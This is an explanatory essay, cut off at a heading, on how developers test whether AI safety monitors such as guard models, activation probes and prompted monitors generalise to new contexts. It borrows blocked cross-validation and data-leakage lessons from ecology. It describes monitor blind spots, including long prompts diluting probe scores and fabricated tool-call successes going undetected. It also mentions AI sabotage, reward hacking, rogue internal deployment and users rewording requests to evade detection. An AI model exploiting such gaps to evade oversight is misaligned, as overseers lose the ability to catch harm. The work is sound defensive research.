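# Validating that AI safety monitors work in contexts they were never trained on

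## What safety monitors are and how they are scored

A safety monitor is any system that scores an AI's inputs, outputs, actions or internal states for signs of harm or misbehaviour. Some monitors look for users who want help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon. Others check the AI itself for sabotage or for work that nobody requested. The AI in these cases is usually an agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands and using software tools. When the score is high enough, the developer can block a reply, stop the agent or have a person review the transcript.

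Developers use monitors because training a model to behave well does not work reliably. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind monitors incoming requests because current training methods do not make language models refuse harmful requests robustly enough. Laboratories rely on monitors even more for the agents they run internally. Monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) report in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors have become the main form of oversight for these agents.

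### Guard models, probes and prompted monitors

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to label conversations safe or unsafe. It reads the text of a conversation and outputs a probability that the conversation is unsafe. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built their guard models in a typical way. They took pretrained models, added a final layer that produces a safety score instead of text, and trained the result on 85,164 conversations that a separate language model had graded for harm.

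Anthropic trains its guard models on synthetic data. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described permitted and forbidden content in a plain-language "constitution" and generated training conversations from it. They trained one classifier for users' prompts and another for the model's replies. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that judges each reply together with its prompt, because some harmful replies look benign on their own.

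A probe is a much smaller thing. Its input is the monitored model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) on the way to its output. In the simplest version, training finds one weight for each number in the list. The probe takes the weighted sum at every token, averages the sums over the whole text, adds a constant and squeezes the result into a score between 0 and 1. With x_j for the activations at token j, n for the number of tokens, w for the weights, b for the constant and σ for the squeezing function, that is:

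score = σ( (w·x_1 + w·x_2 + … + w·x_n) / n + b )

The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so running a probe on them takes almost no extra compute. The best probes that Kramár and colleagues built had error rates comparable to those of full Gemini models used for the same task, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

A prompted monitor is a general language model that judges a transcript by following written instructions, without special training. Martin and Roger (2026) print the instructions they used in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* Those for agents list side tasks, sabotage and attempts to evade oversight, and tell the model to look for gaps between what the user requested and what the agent did, or between what the agent did and what it reported. The model can answer with a single character, 1 or 0, and the score is then the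 probability of "1" divided by the combined probability of "1" and "0". Alternatively, it can reason at length and then give a score from 0 to 100. Prompting suits domains where labelled examples are scarce, although Martin and Roger note that it gives up some of the robustness of fine-tuning.

The transcript may include the monitored model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI already monitors this text in its internal agents and frontier reasoning models. One target of this monitoring is reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

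In 2026, AI laboratories mostly run these monitors in stages, starting with those that need the least compute. Anthropic's system passes all traffic through a linear probe and sends whatever is flagged to a second stage, which combines a probe with a fine-tuned classifier. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system silently on real traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Google DeepMind uses misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini. In its experiments, a probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8%, to a prompted Gemini model. The combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error bars are wide.

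OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a system with more layers for internal use: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. A companion document from November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, lists monitoring, sandboxing and blocking among the safeguards the company applies from training through public release.

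### Data splits, thresholds and scores

Developers usually divide their labelled examples into a training set, a validation set and a test set. They use the training set to fit the monitor's weights and the validation set to make the remaining choices, such as which version to keep. They use the test set only at the end, to get an unbiased estimate of performance. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points, kept the version with the lowest validation loss and reported its error on the test data.

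The most common way to separate training examples from test examples is to shuffle them all and split them at random. Random cross-validation does this repeatedly. For example, a developer might divide the shuffled examples into five equal parts, train on four and test on the fifth, rotate until each part has been the test set once, and report the average score. This average estimates how well the monitor would do on more examples from the same source. Even that estimate can be too high if the training data contains near-copies of test examples, which is a form of leakage.

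The developer turns scores into decisions by picking a threshold and flagging everything above it. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce them, so neither means much without the other. AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

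Suppose a monitor scores ten invented transcripts, four of them harmful, and the developer sets the threshold at 0.5.

| Transcript | Score | Truth | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | harmful | yes |
| B | 0.88 | harmful | yes |
| C | 0.72 | harmless | yes |
| D | 0.61 | harmful | yes |
| E | 0.44 | harmless | no |
| F | 0.35 | harmful | no |
| G | 0.30 | harmless | no |
| H | 0.21 | harmless | no |
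| I | 0.12 | harmless | no |
| J | 0.05 | harmless | no |

Four harmful and six harmless transcripts make 24 pairs of one harmful and one harmless transcript. A and B each outscore all six harmless transcripts, D outscores five and F outscores four. The monitor therefore ranks 21 of the 24 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.875. At the threshold of 0.5, it catches A, B and D but misses F, for a recall of 75%, and it wrongly flags C, for a false positive rate of one in six, about 17%. A threshold of 0.8 would remove the false alarm but cut recall to 50%. A threshold of 0.33 would catch all four harmful transcripts but raise two false alarms.

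AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the table were halved, AUC would still be 0.875, but a threshold left at 0.5 would catch nothing. So a good AUC in a new setting does not show that the old threshold still works there.

A monitor with a false positive rate of 17% would be useless in practice, since nearly all real traffic is harmless. Working thresholds are far stricter. Feng and colleagues set theirs so that only 1% of familiar, safe conversations score above it (about 22 of the 2,160 safe test conversations), and report recall at that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues tuned several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and a chatbot. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors on the validation data, in which the false positive rate on ordinary traffic counted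 ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks. For strong classifiers, Martin and Roger replace AUC with a variant that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. Ordinary AUC also counts performance at false positive rates that no developer would accept.

### Why deployment differs from the test set

All of these numbers measure performance only on the examples used to compute them. The examples a monitor is used on may differ, even in something as simple as length. Kramár and colleagues trained probes only on fairly short prompts. Their simple linear probe missed 13.7% of short attacks, but at the same threshold it missed 99.1% of attack requests placed in very long prompts full of computer code. Averaging is probably the cause, since a few suspicious tokens barely change an average over hundreds of thousands.

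Two other probes in the same study performed similarly on short attacks but very differently on long ones. An attention probe, which learns which tokens to weight most heavily across the whole text, missed 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of long ones. A probe that applies similar weighting inside a sliding window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result missed 8.6% of short attacks and 3.0% of long ones. This is more worrying for anyone who relies on an ordinary test, because the difference between the two probes on long attacks could not have been predicted from their short-prompt scores.

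New tools and new kinds of failure can do similar damage. Feng and colleagues deliberately left seven kinds of misbehaviour out of their training data. With the threshold set at 1% false positives, their guard model caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the kinds it was trained on, but an average of 38.8% across the seven unseen kinds. It caught 82.7% of replies in which the assistant tries to control the user, but only 0.6% of conversations in which the assistant pretends that a missing tool exists or that a failed tool call succeeded. Every tool call in the training data had succeeded and was labelled "safe", so the guard model apparently learned that tool calls are safe.

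A change of language caused less trouble, at least in terms of false alarms. When Feng and colleagues translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them. They didn't include harmful Swahili conversations, so the test doesn't show how many of those the guard model would miss.

Users and tasks vary too, and Kramár and colleagues built some of this variation into their data. They took ordinary traffic from one Google product for training and from another for testing. For harmless traffic, they used only non-coding prompts in validation and only coding prompts in testing. This is a harder test than a random split, but the researchers still had to think of the differences in advance. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures appear only in the full range of real use, however much testing came before.

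Finally, the monitored model changes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks produced new types of failure that existing evaluations had not caught before deployment, and OpenAI paused access. A new model can also change the evidence available to the monitor. A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so a replacement model generally needs a new probe. For monitors that depend on the chain of thought, Guan and colleagues distinguish between text that lacks the relevant information and text that contains it in a form the monitor cannot interpret. OpenAI therefore measures each model's monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can predict a property of the model's behaviour from such evidence. Developers may be slow to notice any of these changes after release, because real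 harms are rare and thresholds can drift.

### The ecological counterpart

Ecologists face a similar problem with species distribution models, which relate records of where a species has been found to the local environment and predict where else it could live. Zhang, Huettmann and colleagues (2019), in *The use of classification and regression algorithms using the random forests method*, set out the procedure for 52 tree species in China. They divided the country into cells 8 km across and described each cell by five climate variables, including mean temperature and annual rainfall. They used the records only as evidence of where a tree grows, so they sampled "pseudo-absences" from places well away from any known site. A random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees, then gave every cell a score between 0 and 1. As with a safety monitor, AUC measures how well the scores separate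 the two classes, here presence and absence, and a threshold turns each score into a yes or no, which here produces a map.

Ecologists often want predictions for another region or a future climate, outside the conditions in which their data were collected. Nearby sites tend to resemble each other, so a random split tests a model largely on neighbours of its training sites. Zhang and colleagues instead recommend holding out whole geographical blocks, which tests whether the model transfers and not only whether it can fill gaps between known points. Applying this idea to AI monitors is an analogy, not an established result, in which a transcript corresponds to a site, a safety label to a record of the species, and a new deployment to a new region. The analogy is imperfect because deployments have no short list of measured variables, like temperature and rainfall, to show how far apart they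 are. Unlike a tree, a person attacking a monitor can also adapt to avoid detection, by rewording a request until it passes.

According to monika_j and Hobbhahn, developers should have to defend the claim that their monitors would detect a "rogue internal deployment" if one occurred, meaning roughly an AI running inside the company but outside its developers' control. Nobody can gather a large sample of such events beforehand. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic and has people try to defeat the system. Each of these is a substitute for the cases that matter most, and how much confidence it provides depends on the more general question of what evidence justifies trusting a monitor in a context absent from its training data.

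## How training data leaks into test results

A test score is evidence of how a monitor will perform in a new setting only if the test examples are about as unfamiliar to the monitor as that setting will be. Leakage makes test examples more familiar than they look. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the thing it predicts, created by how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. The relationship does not hold in the setting the researchers care about, so the test score is usually too high.

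They sort leakage into eight types, in three groups:

| Group | Type | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Poor separation of training and test data | No test set | Researchers test the model on its own training data. |
| | Joint pre-processing | Researchers copy rare examples to balance the data before splitting it, so copies land on both sides. |
| | Joint feature selection | Researchers choose the model's inputs by looking at all the data, including the test set. |
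| | Duplicates | The same example appears in both sets. |
| Illegitimate inputs | Illegitimate inputs | An input gives away the answer, such as the use of blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. |
| Wrong test distribution | Temporal leakage | A model meant to predict the future trains on data from after the test period. |
| | Non-independence | Training and test examples come from the same people or units, such as two tissue images from one patient. |
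| | Sampling bias | The test set omits part of the population that the claim covers, such as borderline cases of autism. |

Earlier work did not count sampling bias as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan do, because it has the same cause and effect as other forms of leakage, even though it can occur when the training and test data share nothing.

Their survey drew on 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together identified 294 affected papers. They call this a lower bound, partly because most of the reviewers read only the papers, not the code. The list on the project's website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields by its last update in May 2024.

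Ecology is one of those fields. Stock, Gregr and Chan (2023), in *Data leakage jeopardizes ecological applications of machine learning*, warn that many uses of machine learning in ecology have data leakage and produce misleading results. They want ecologists to develop their own version of Kapoor and Narayanan's "model info sheet", a list of 21 questions that require researchers to argue explicitly that their results are free of leakage.

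Most of the errors in the table are easy to fix once somebody notices them. Non-independence is harder to fix because it can occur even when every example is unique and the code is correct. It is also the type ecologists have studied most closely.

### How neighbours inflate a score

Ecologists call the resemblance between nearby sites spatial autocorrelation. Consider a model that predicts the weight of wood at a forest site from climate records and satellite images. Sites a few kilometres apart also share causes that nobody measured, such as an old fire or a history of logging. In simplified form:

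biomass = effect of the measured variables + local effect + noise

The local effect is the combined result of the unmeasured causes, and it is roughly the same across a neighbourhood. It has no general relationship with climate or satellite images, so nothing learned about it in one region helps in another.

A flexible model can still, in effect, learn the typical biomass of each neighbourhood in the training data, because each has its own combination of temperature, rainfall, altitude and so on that identifies it. A randomly chosen test site nearly always has training sites close by, so the model has already learned the typical biomass there and predicts well. It can't rely on this in a new region, where it had no training sites.

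The difference can be large. Suppose the measured variables account for 10% of the variation in biomass, the local effect for 45% and noise for the rest. The usual score for such a model is R², here the share of the variation that its predictions account for. A model that has learned both the general relationship and every local effect would have an R² of 0.55 on a random test set and 0.10 in a new region, and the second score could not be estimated from the first alone.

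### The central African forest study

*Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (Ploton, Mortier and colleagues, 2020) found a gap of about this size in real data. Two widely used maps of the carbon in tropical forests showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa, even though both came from models with good validation scores. Ploton and colleagues suspected the validation method, so they reproduced it with an unusually good dataset of 11.8 million trees, measured by logging inventories in more than 190,000 plots across five countries. They combined the plots into about 60,000 pixels, each one kilometre across, and removed those with patchy forest, too few plots, or recent clearing or fire. This left 28,225 pixels for the model.

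The model was a random forest with 36 inputs, nine from satellite images and 27 describing climate, terrain and soil. In random ten-fold cross-validation, it had an R² of 0.53 and a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare, or 19%. On this evidence, satellite and climate data predict more than half of the variation in forest biomass.

Ploton and colleagues then measured how far apart pixels can be and still be similar. Biomass was correlated over distances of up to about 120 km, and the inputs over roughly 250 to 500 km, so almost every randomly chosen test pixel had many training pixels within range. To separate the test pixels from the training pixels, they grouped the pixels into 44 clusters, each at most 150 km across, and held out one cluster at a time. R² fell to 0.14 and the typical error rose to 77.5 tonnes per hectare, barely better than the 82 tonnes per hectare from always guessing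 the average of the training pixels.

In a further test, the researchers predicted one pixel at a time after deleting every training pixel within a chosen radius, from 0 to 150 km. R² was 0.50 with nothing deleted, about 0.15 with a radius of 50 km, and close to zero beyond 100 km. Deleting neighbours could also have removed the only training pixels with a similar climate, making the test unfairly hard, so the researchers used only test pixels whose conditions stayed within the range of the remaining training data. Unfamiliar conditions are therefore unlikely to explain much of the fall in R².

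The most informative comparison was with a second random forest that received only each pixel's map coordinates. It performed about as well as the full model at every radius, so the 36 satellite and environmental inputs added little or no predictive power beyond location. Ploton and colleagues also predicted location from those inputs and could place a pixel to within about 25 km. The full model was using the inputs as a proxy for location.

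The usual diagnostic check did not reveal this. Ecologists often examine a model's residuals, the differences between observed and predicted values, to see whether neighbouring residuals are alike. If they are, the model probably lacks some cause that varies across the landscape. Here the residuals from random cross-validation showed no such pattern, because the model had picked up the local effect from neighbouring training pixels and its predictions already included it. Residuals without a pattern therefore don't show whether a model learned a general relationship or memorised places. Developers who read through a monitor's mistakes on a random test set have a similar problem, because they won't see the cases where a shortcut gave the right answer.

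The forest model's problem also appears in a global map of soil nematodes, which are tiny worms. The model behind the map used 73 inputs and had a reported R² of 0.86. When Ploton and colleagues gave a model only the coordinates from the same data, its R² was 0.80.

Their satellite inputs were ten-year averages that left out seasonal change, and better use of the images might predict more. They claim only that the earlier carbon maps would be no better than simple interpolation between measured points, not that the maps are wrong. Wadoux and colleagues have since disputed whether spatial cross-validation is the right way to judge such maps. Even so, an R² of 0.53 on random test pixels is not evidence that the model works 100 km away from its data.

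Leakage can also make the wrong model look best, because flexible models are better at memorising neighbourhoods. Ploton and colleagues saw less obvious overfitting when they used linear models on the same data. Stock and colleagues illustrate the problem with 2,000 artificial datasets designed to resemble satellite studies of marine life. Simple linear models had the lowest true errors on most of them, but random forests appeared to have the lowest errors under random cross-validation. Holding out spatial blocks reduced this bias but did not remove it.

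The same thing happened in political science. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined 12 papers on predicting civil war and found errors in four, which were the only ones to report that complex models beat logistic regression, an older and simpler method. After correction, three of the advantages vanished and the fourth shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUC. Similarly, leakage from a random split could make a large fine-tuned guard model look better than a simple probe, although none of these studies tested monitors.

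### Dependences in monitor data

Monitor data have no spatial coordinates, but many examples are related because they have a common origin. At least eight such dependences are well documented. Ploton and colleagues measured a range of 120 km for the dependence in their data, but nobody has measured a comparable "range" for these.

Datasets with different names may take examples from the same source. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 34 of the 59 from 2024 took some or all of their examples from older ones. One called QHarm comes entirely from conversations that Anthropic released in 2022. BeaverTails, which developers often use to train and test guard models, takes its prompts from HH-RLHF, the wider Anthropic collection that includes those conversations, according to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust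 Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025). A developer who trained on BeaverTails and tested on QHarm might think that the test data were new. Source matters because many datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, and a simple classifier can tell from a language model's activations which dataset a prompt came from, as Fomin (2026) found in *When Benchmarks Lie*. A monitor can then predict whether a prompt is harmful by recognizing its dataset, much as the forest model relied on coordinates.

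A shared prompt template links datasets more closely. Mosscap and Gandalf are two collections of attempts to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. In Fomin's benchmark, every example from either collection has the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), which contains the password "LIGHTHOUSE" and an instruction not to reveal it. A monitor could score well by recognising that prompt without learning anything about the attacks. Fomin merged the two collections so that one could not appear in training while the other served as the test. Templates can also make a dataset look far more varied than it is. HolisticBias, a test for social bias, contains about 460,000 cases built from 26 sentence templates.

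Training and test examples can also share a base task. BIPIA is a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system will read. Its examples are ordinary tasks, such as summarising an email, analysing code or interpreting a table, with malicious instructions inserted. If the same email appears in training with one attack and in testing with another, the monitor has already been trained on most of the test example. The attack's position can also be a clue. Fomin used the version of BIPIA that always puts the attack at the end, so a monitor trained on part of it could learn to check only the end.

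Training and test examples from the same conversation often contain exactly the same text. SafeRLHF contains 82,000 questions with two labelled responses each, according to *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026). If a developer shuffles the responses and puts 80% of them in the training set, about four in five test responses will answer a question that also appears in the training set. If both responses to a dangerous question tend to be unsafe, the monitor can get the label right by remembering the question. Putting one image of a patient in the training set and another in the test set is the same error.

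Near-duplicates are the most familiar problem, but exact matching finds only some of them. In *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, Narendra (2026) checked public collections of attacks for overlap before using them to test a probe. One check looked for any run of 13 consecutive words shared with another source, and the other used a language model to measure similarity in meaning. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, had little word-for-word overlap, but about 15% of its prompts were close paraphrases of prompts in other sources. For HarmBench, another popular set, the figure was about 10%. Narendra excluded both. Harmless data can overlap too. Fomin found that 10.5% of the examples in his benchmark were exact duplicates across datasets, and all of these duplicates were harmless.

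Such overlap can inflate test scores. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) reports that duplicates in SecretBench, a dataset for training AI models to find passwords and keys left in code, significantly inflate the models' scores. In *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse and colleagues added test data to the training data of models that detect vulnerable code. Adding 20% of the test set raised F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct, by about 0.08 to 0.11. The increase was almost proportional to the amount of test data added.

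Overlap does not always inflate a score, though. *StepGuard* (2026), which presents a monitor for agents, reports a search for the training example closest to each test example, by task instruction and by tool description. The results suggested that near-duplicate instructions were unlikely to explain the monitor's scores. But according to the paper, similarity alone cannot show whether the overlap helped. To find out, a developer would have to remove the similar examples, retrain the monitor and compare the scores.

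The remaining dependences come from AI models used to build the data, including the model that generates the text. Röttger and colleagues found that language models had written all the prompts in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023, most often some version of GPT-3.5. According to *GSPR* (2025), 87% of the data in WildGuard, a widely used training set for guard models, is synthetic. Each model's text has characteristic phrasing and structure. If one model wrote most of the harmful examples and people wrote most of the harmless ones, a monitor can learn to detect that model's writing instead of harmful content.

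Leakage can also come from the labelling model. When the same model labels both the training and the test data, a monitor is marked correct for reproducing that model's mistakes. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes how the second version of Nvidia's Aegis dataset combines human annotation with a "multi-LLM jury" that labels responses as safe or unsafe, and Feng and colleagues used a language model to grade their training conversations. The labelling model's mistakes can be large. Evertz and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-4 on the same hateful and ordinary tweets, and the versions caught 82%, 62% and 41% of the hateful ones. One of the newer versions classified an abusive tweet about unvaccinated people as toxic but not hateful, although the dataset labelled it hate. A monitor trained and tested on labels from one version could score very well and still miss much of what another version,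 or a person, would call hate.

Finally, the base model may have seen the test data in pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text before any monitor is built. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, lists BIPIA among the public datasets that are almost certainly in the pretraining data of any detector built on a modern language model. Developers can rarely check, because many model providers no longer disclose what they trained on. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that leakage affected all of the work in 15 papers and part of it in five. In another 27, leakage was likely but unproven, for example because the test data had been online before the model's training cutoff.

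### What a better split can remove

A random split treats every example as independent. A better split puts each group of related examples entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. This addresses only some of the dependences above.

| Dependence | What to keep on one side of the split | What the split leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Source dataset | Everything descended from the same original collection | Similar methods in separate collections |
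| Prompt template | Every example built from the template | Templates with similar wording |
| Base task | Every version of the task, harmful and harmless | Other tasks of the same general type |
| Conversation | All turns and alternative responses | Other conversations by the same user |
| Near-duplicates | Each cluster of similar examples | Paraphrases that the similarity search misses |
| Generating model | Everything one model wrote, if several models wrote the data | The whole dependence, if one model wrote everything |
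| Labelling model | No grouping helps if one model labelled everything | The labeller's mistakes, on both sides |
| Pretraining exposure | No grouping helps | Whatever the base model has already seen |

Fixing leaks through labels or pretraining requires new data rather than a new split of the old data. For labels, developers can have people, or at least an unrelated model, relabel the test set. For pretraining, *Gate AI* recommends testing on new kinds of attack written after the base model's training cutoff. Such a test set goes out of date because later base models may have been trained on it. Keeping it private would slow this down.

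Even where grouping works, it can remove one dependence between training and test data and leave another. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (Cerqua, Letta and Pinto, 2024) describes the ways to split data that follow the same units over time, such as yearly records for US counties. A random split of the records leaks information across both counties and years. Holding out whole counties stops the leak across counties, but the model still learns national trends from the same years it is tested on. Holding out the latest years stops the leak across years, but the same counties appear in both the training and test sets.

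The right choice among these splits depends on what the model is for. Someone forecasting next year's income in the same counties will have those counties' past records, so it is fair for the model to use them. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise don't count dependence between training and test data as leakage if the intended use has the same dependence. For a monitor that will stay on one product, a test on later weeks of that product's traffic may be fair even if many users and tasks recur. The same test would be far too easy for a monitor that will be moved to a different product.

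All of these remedies assume that developers know how their examples are related. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the general problem hard because researchers often do not know this. Researchers can at least group plots of forest by their coordinates. A safety conversation may have passed through several datasets, rewrites and labelling models, and a developer cannot group examples by a template or generating model that nobody recorded.

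## Blocked cross-validation and how to choose the blocks

Blocked cross-validation works like random cross-validation, except that the developer holds out whole groups of related examples, or blocks, instead of random examples. Deciding what counts as a block is the difficult part, because the developer can usually group the same data in several ways, and each grouping measures performance in a different situation.

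*mlr3spatiotempcv* (Schratz, Becker and colleagues, 2024), which presents software for such tests, gives an example. A model learns to identify crops in satellite images from 2,000 grid cells in 100 fields. Each field grows a single crop, so the crops in those 100 fields are already known from the training data. The model is meant for other fields, so the test should hold out whole fields. If the model will be used in a neighbouring region, the test should hold out whole sub-regions instead.

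### A five-step procedure

Much of the later work in ecology builds on Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*. They recommend five steps:

1. Find the dependence structure. For data spread over space or time, plot how similar observations are at increasing distances. For grouped data, measure how much of the variation lies between groups at each level. The result is a rough minimum for the blocks: at least as wide as the distance over which observations resemble each other, or at least as high as the level where groups differ most.
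2. State the prediction goal. The model may have to predict for new places, times or groups, for new conditions, or for both.
3. Draw blocks to match that goal. A model for new herds needs whole herds as blocks, and a forecast needs periods about as long as the one it will cover.
4. Run the validation, either to choose between models, to estimate the error, or both. Each round's test set, called a fold, can contain many blocks.
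5. Fit the final model. One option is to retrain on all the data and treat the error estimate as slightly conservative, since the final model has more training data than the tested ones. The other is to keep the model from every round and average their predictions. The tests then apply directly to the models in use, but each of those models has missed part of the data.

Step 1 uses the raw data because a model's residuals can hide the dependence, as they did for the central African forest model.

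Like Kapoor and Narayanan, Roberts and colleagues accept that a random split may be fair when a model will only make predictions for the places, periods or individuals its training data came from.

### New groups and new conditions

Step 2 separates two kinds of novelty that often occur together. A forest that is new to a model can have a familiar climate, or it can be hotter than anything in the training data. Ecologists use the term "predictor space" for the range of input values and the combinations in which they occur. Predicting within the familiar part of that space is interpolation, and predicting outside that part is extrapolation.

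Roberts and colleagues cross the two kinds of novelty in a two-by-two table. Each cell gives the error that a test estimates correctly:

| | Predictor space split at random | Predictor space split into blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Related examples split at random | Interpolation error, if the examples are independent | Extrapolation error, if the examples are independent |
| Related examples kept together | Interpolation error, even if the examples are dependent | Extrapolation error, even if the examples are dependent |

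The top row is safe only for data without dependence, which is rare in ecology and probably just as rare in monitor data. Suppose a developer trains a monitor on short transcripts and tests it on long ones, but the same tasks appear in both sets, as in the top right cell. The test includes the difficulty of long transcripts, but the score may be too high because the monitor can recognise the tasks. Roberts and colleagues warn of the same problem in a study of Douglas-fir, where they split the data by climate alone.

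The bottom left cell suits a monitor that will be used on new tasks of a familiar length, language and format. The bottom right cell suits one that will be used on new tasks in new formats.

### Landscapes, elk and invented species

Roberts and colleagues tested blocking on simulated data, where they could calculate the true error. They generated 100 artificial landscapes, each a 50-by-50 grid, in which the abundance of a species depended in complicated ways on four environmental variables. They trained a random forest on each landscape and estimated its error by several methods. All the landscapes followed the same rules, so they could find the true error by testing each model on the other 99.

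Random cross-validation gave error estimates that were much too low. Blocked cross-validation and buffered leave-one-out gave estimates much closer to the true error. Buffered leave-one-out tests one observation at a time after removing all training data within a set distance (the buffer), as Ploton and colleagues did with their pixels.

Residuals were correlated up to a distance of about 10 cells. A buffer of about that width was enough, but blocks had to be substantially wider, probably because most cells in a block are near its edge. In a block of 10 by 10 cells with training data on every side, even the middle cells are only five cells from the nearest training cell.

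Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023) extended this simulation and compared more methods in *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches*. The true error averaged 0.715, while random cross-validation gave 0.440, about 38% too low. In 2% of runs, the random cross-validation estimate fell within the range that covers 90% of the true errors. Holding out groups of neighbouring cells and removing a buffer around each group gave the best results, with around 60% of estimates in that range.

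Buffered leave-one-out did badly here, with only 1.3% of its estimates in the range. Part of the disagreement with Roberts and colleagues may come from how the errors were averaged. Mahoney and colleagues describe calculating a root-mean-square error for each test set and then averaging. In buffered leave-one-out, each test set is a single cell, so its root-mean-square error is just the absolute error, and the average of absolute errors can never exceed the root-mean-square error of all the cells together. The method could therefore look too optimistic even if it separated training and test data well.

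The elk study used real satellite tracking data for 43 female elk in Alberta, Canada. Roberts and colleagues modelled which kinds of habitat the elk preferred and scored the model by how well its ranking of habitats matched the elk's actual use of them. When they split the position records at random, so that every elk appeared in both training and test data, the model looked outstanding. When they held out whole elk, its scores were notably lower and varied much more from fold to fold. The random split was too optimistic even though the model included a separate term for each elk, which is the usual statistical remedy for repeated measurements.

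A stricter test also required that elk in different folds have non-overlapping home ranges. Scores did not fall any further, which suggests that the individual animal was the right block. A developer could likewise try larger and larger blocks and note where the score stops falling.

In the third study, the dependence came from ancestry. Roberts and colleagues simulated 50 species whose body mass followed a simple curve with latitude, and gave closely related species similar deviations from that curve. They used several methods to choose among eight regressions of increasing complexity, and repeated the simulation 100 times. Random cross-validation, leave-one-out without a buffer, and an ordinary regression judged by a standard formula that penalises complexity performed worst. They found the correct form in only 12–18% of runs and usually chose one that was too complex.

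The best method, at 60%, was a regression with the species' family tree built into its error term, rather than a form of cross-validation. According to Roberts and colleagues, blocked and buffered cross-validation also chose well. Both gave better error estimates than the regression, whose estimates were still too low. Building the dependence into the model is also rarely possible for a monitor, because nobody has a complete record of how safety transcripts are related, and many machine-learning methods have no way to include one.

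### How large the blocks should be

Small blocks leave test examples close to training examples, so the score stays too high. Large blocks can remove conditions from the training data that the final model will have seen. If an ecologist holds out the whole north of a country, the training data may lose every cold site, and the test measures how well the model predicts cold places after seeing none. That is the wrong test if the final model will train on cold sites, which is why critics call blocking too pessimistic. Mahoney and colleagues saw this effect when they divided each landscape into only two blocks and the estimated errors came out too high.

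Roberts and colleagues therefore suggest making blocks no larger than necessary and training on as much of the remaining data as possible, ideally by holding out one block at a time. If several blocks have to share a fold, they can be spread across the map in a checkerboard pattern so that every fold contains a similar mix of conditions. They also consider slightly pessimistic estimates a minor problem compared with unwarranted confidence. This seems right for safety monitors when developers use the score to decide whether to deploy, but a pessimistic test can also lead a developer to discard the better of two monitors.

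Stock (2025), in *Choosing blocks for spatial cross-validation*, tested these choices on 1,426 synthetic datasets that imitate satellite measurements of algae in the Baltic Sea. Block size mattered most by far. Block shape, the number of folds and the assignment of blocks to folds made little difference. With large blocks, for example, cross-validation underestimated one measure of a random forest's error by 25% with hexagons and 24% with squares. Holding out whole subbasins, the natural divisions of the sea, was the best choice overall.

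Even good blocks did not always lead to the right model. One of Stock's three models used map coordinates as inputs and had large true errors. Ten-fold random cross-validation wrongly selected it for more than 99% of the datasets. Holding out subbasins was the best alternative, but it still selected this model for more than half of the datasets.

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, argue that test points should be about as far from the training data as the places where the model will be used, and that this should be the target instead of independence between training and test data. If the training points are spread evenly across the whole area of interest, those distances are short, and a nearly random split is right. If the model will be moved to a new region, the distances are long, so the blocks should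 be large.

For a monitor, each block should be the smallest category that will be entirely new in deployment. A developer who expects new coding tools should hold out transcripts from some coding tools, not all coding transcripts, because the deployed monitor will have been trained on code.

### An example with twelve datasets

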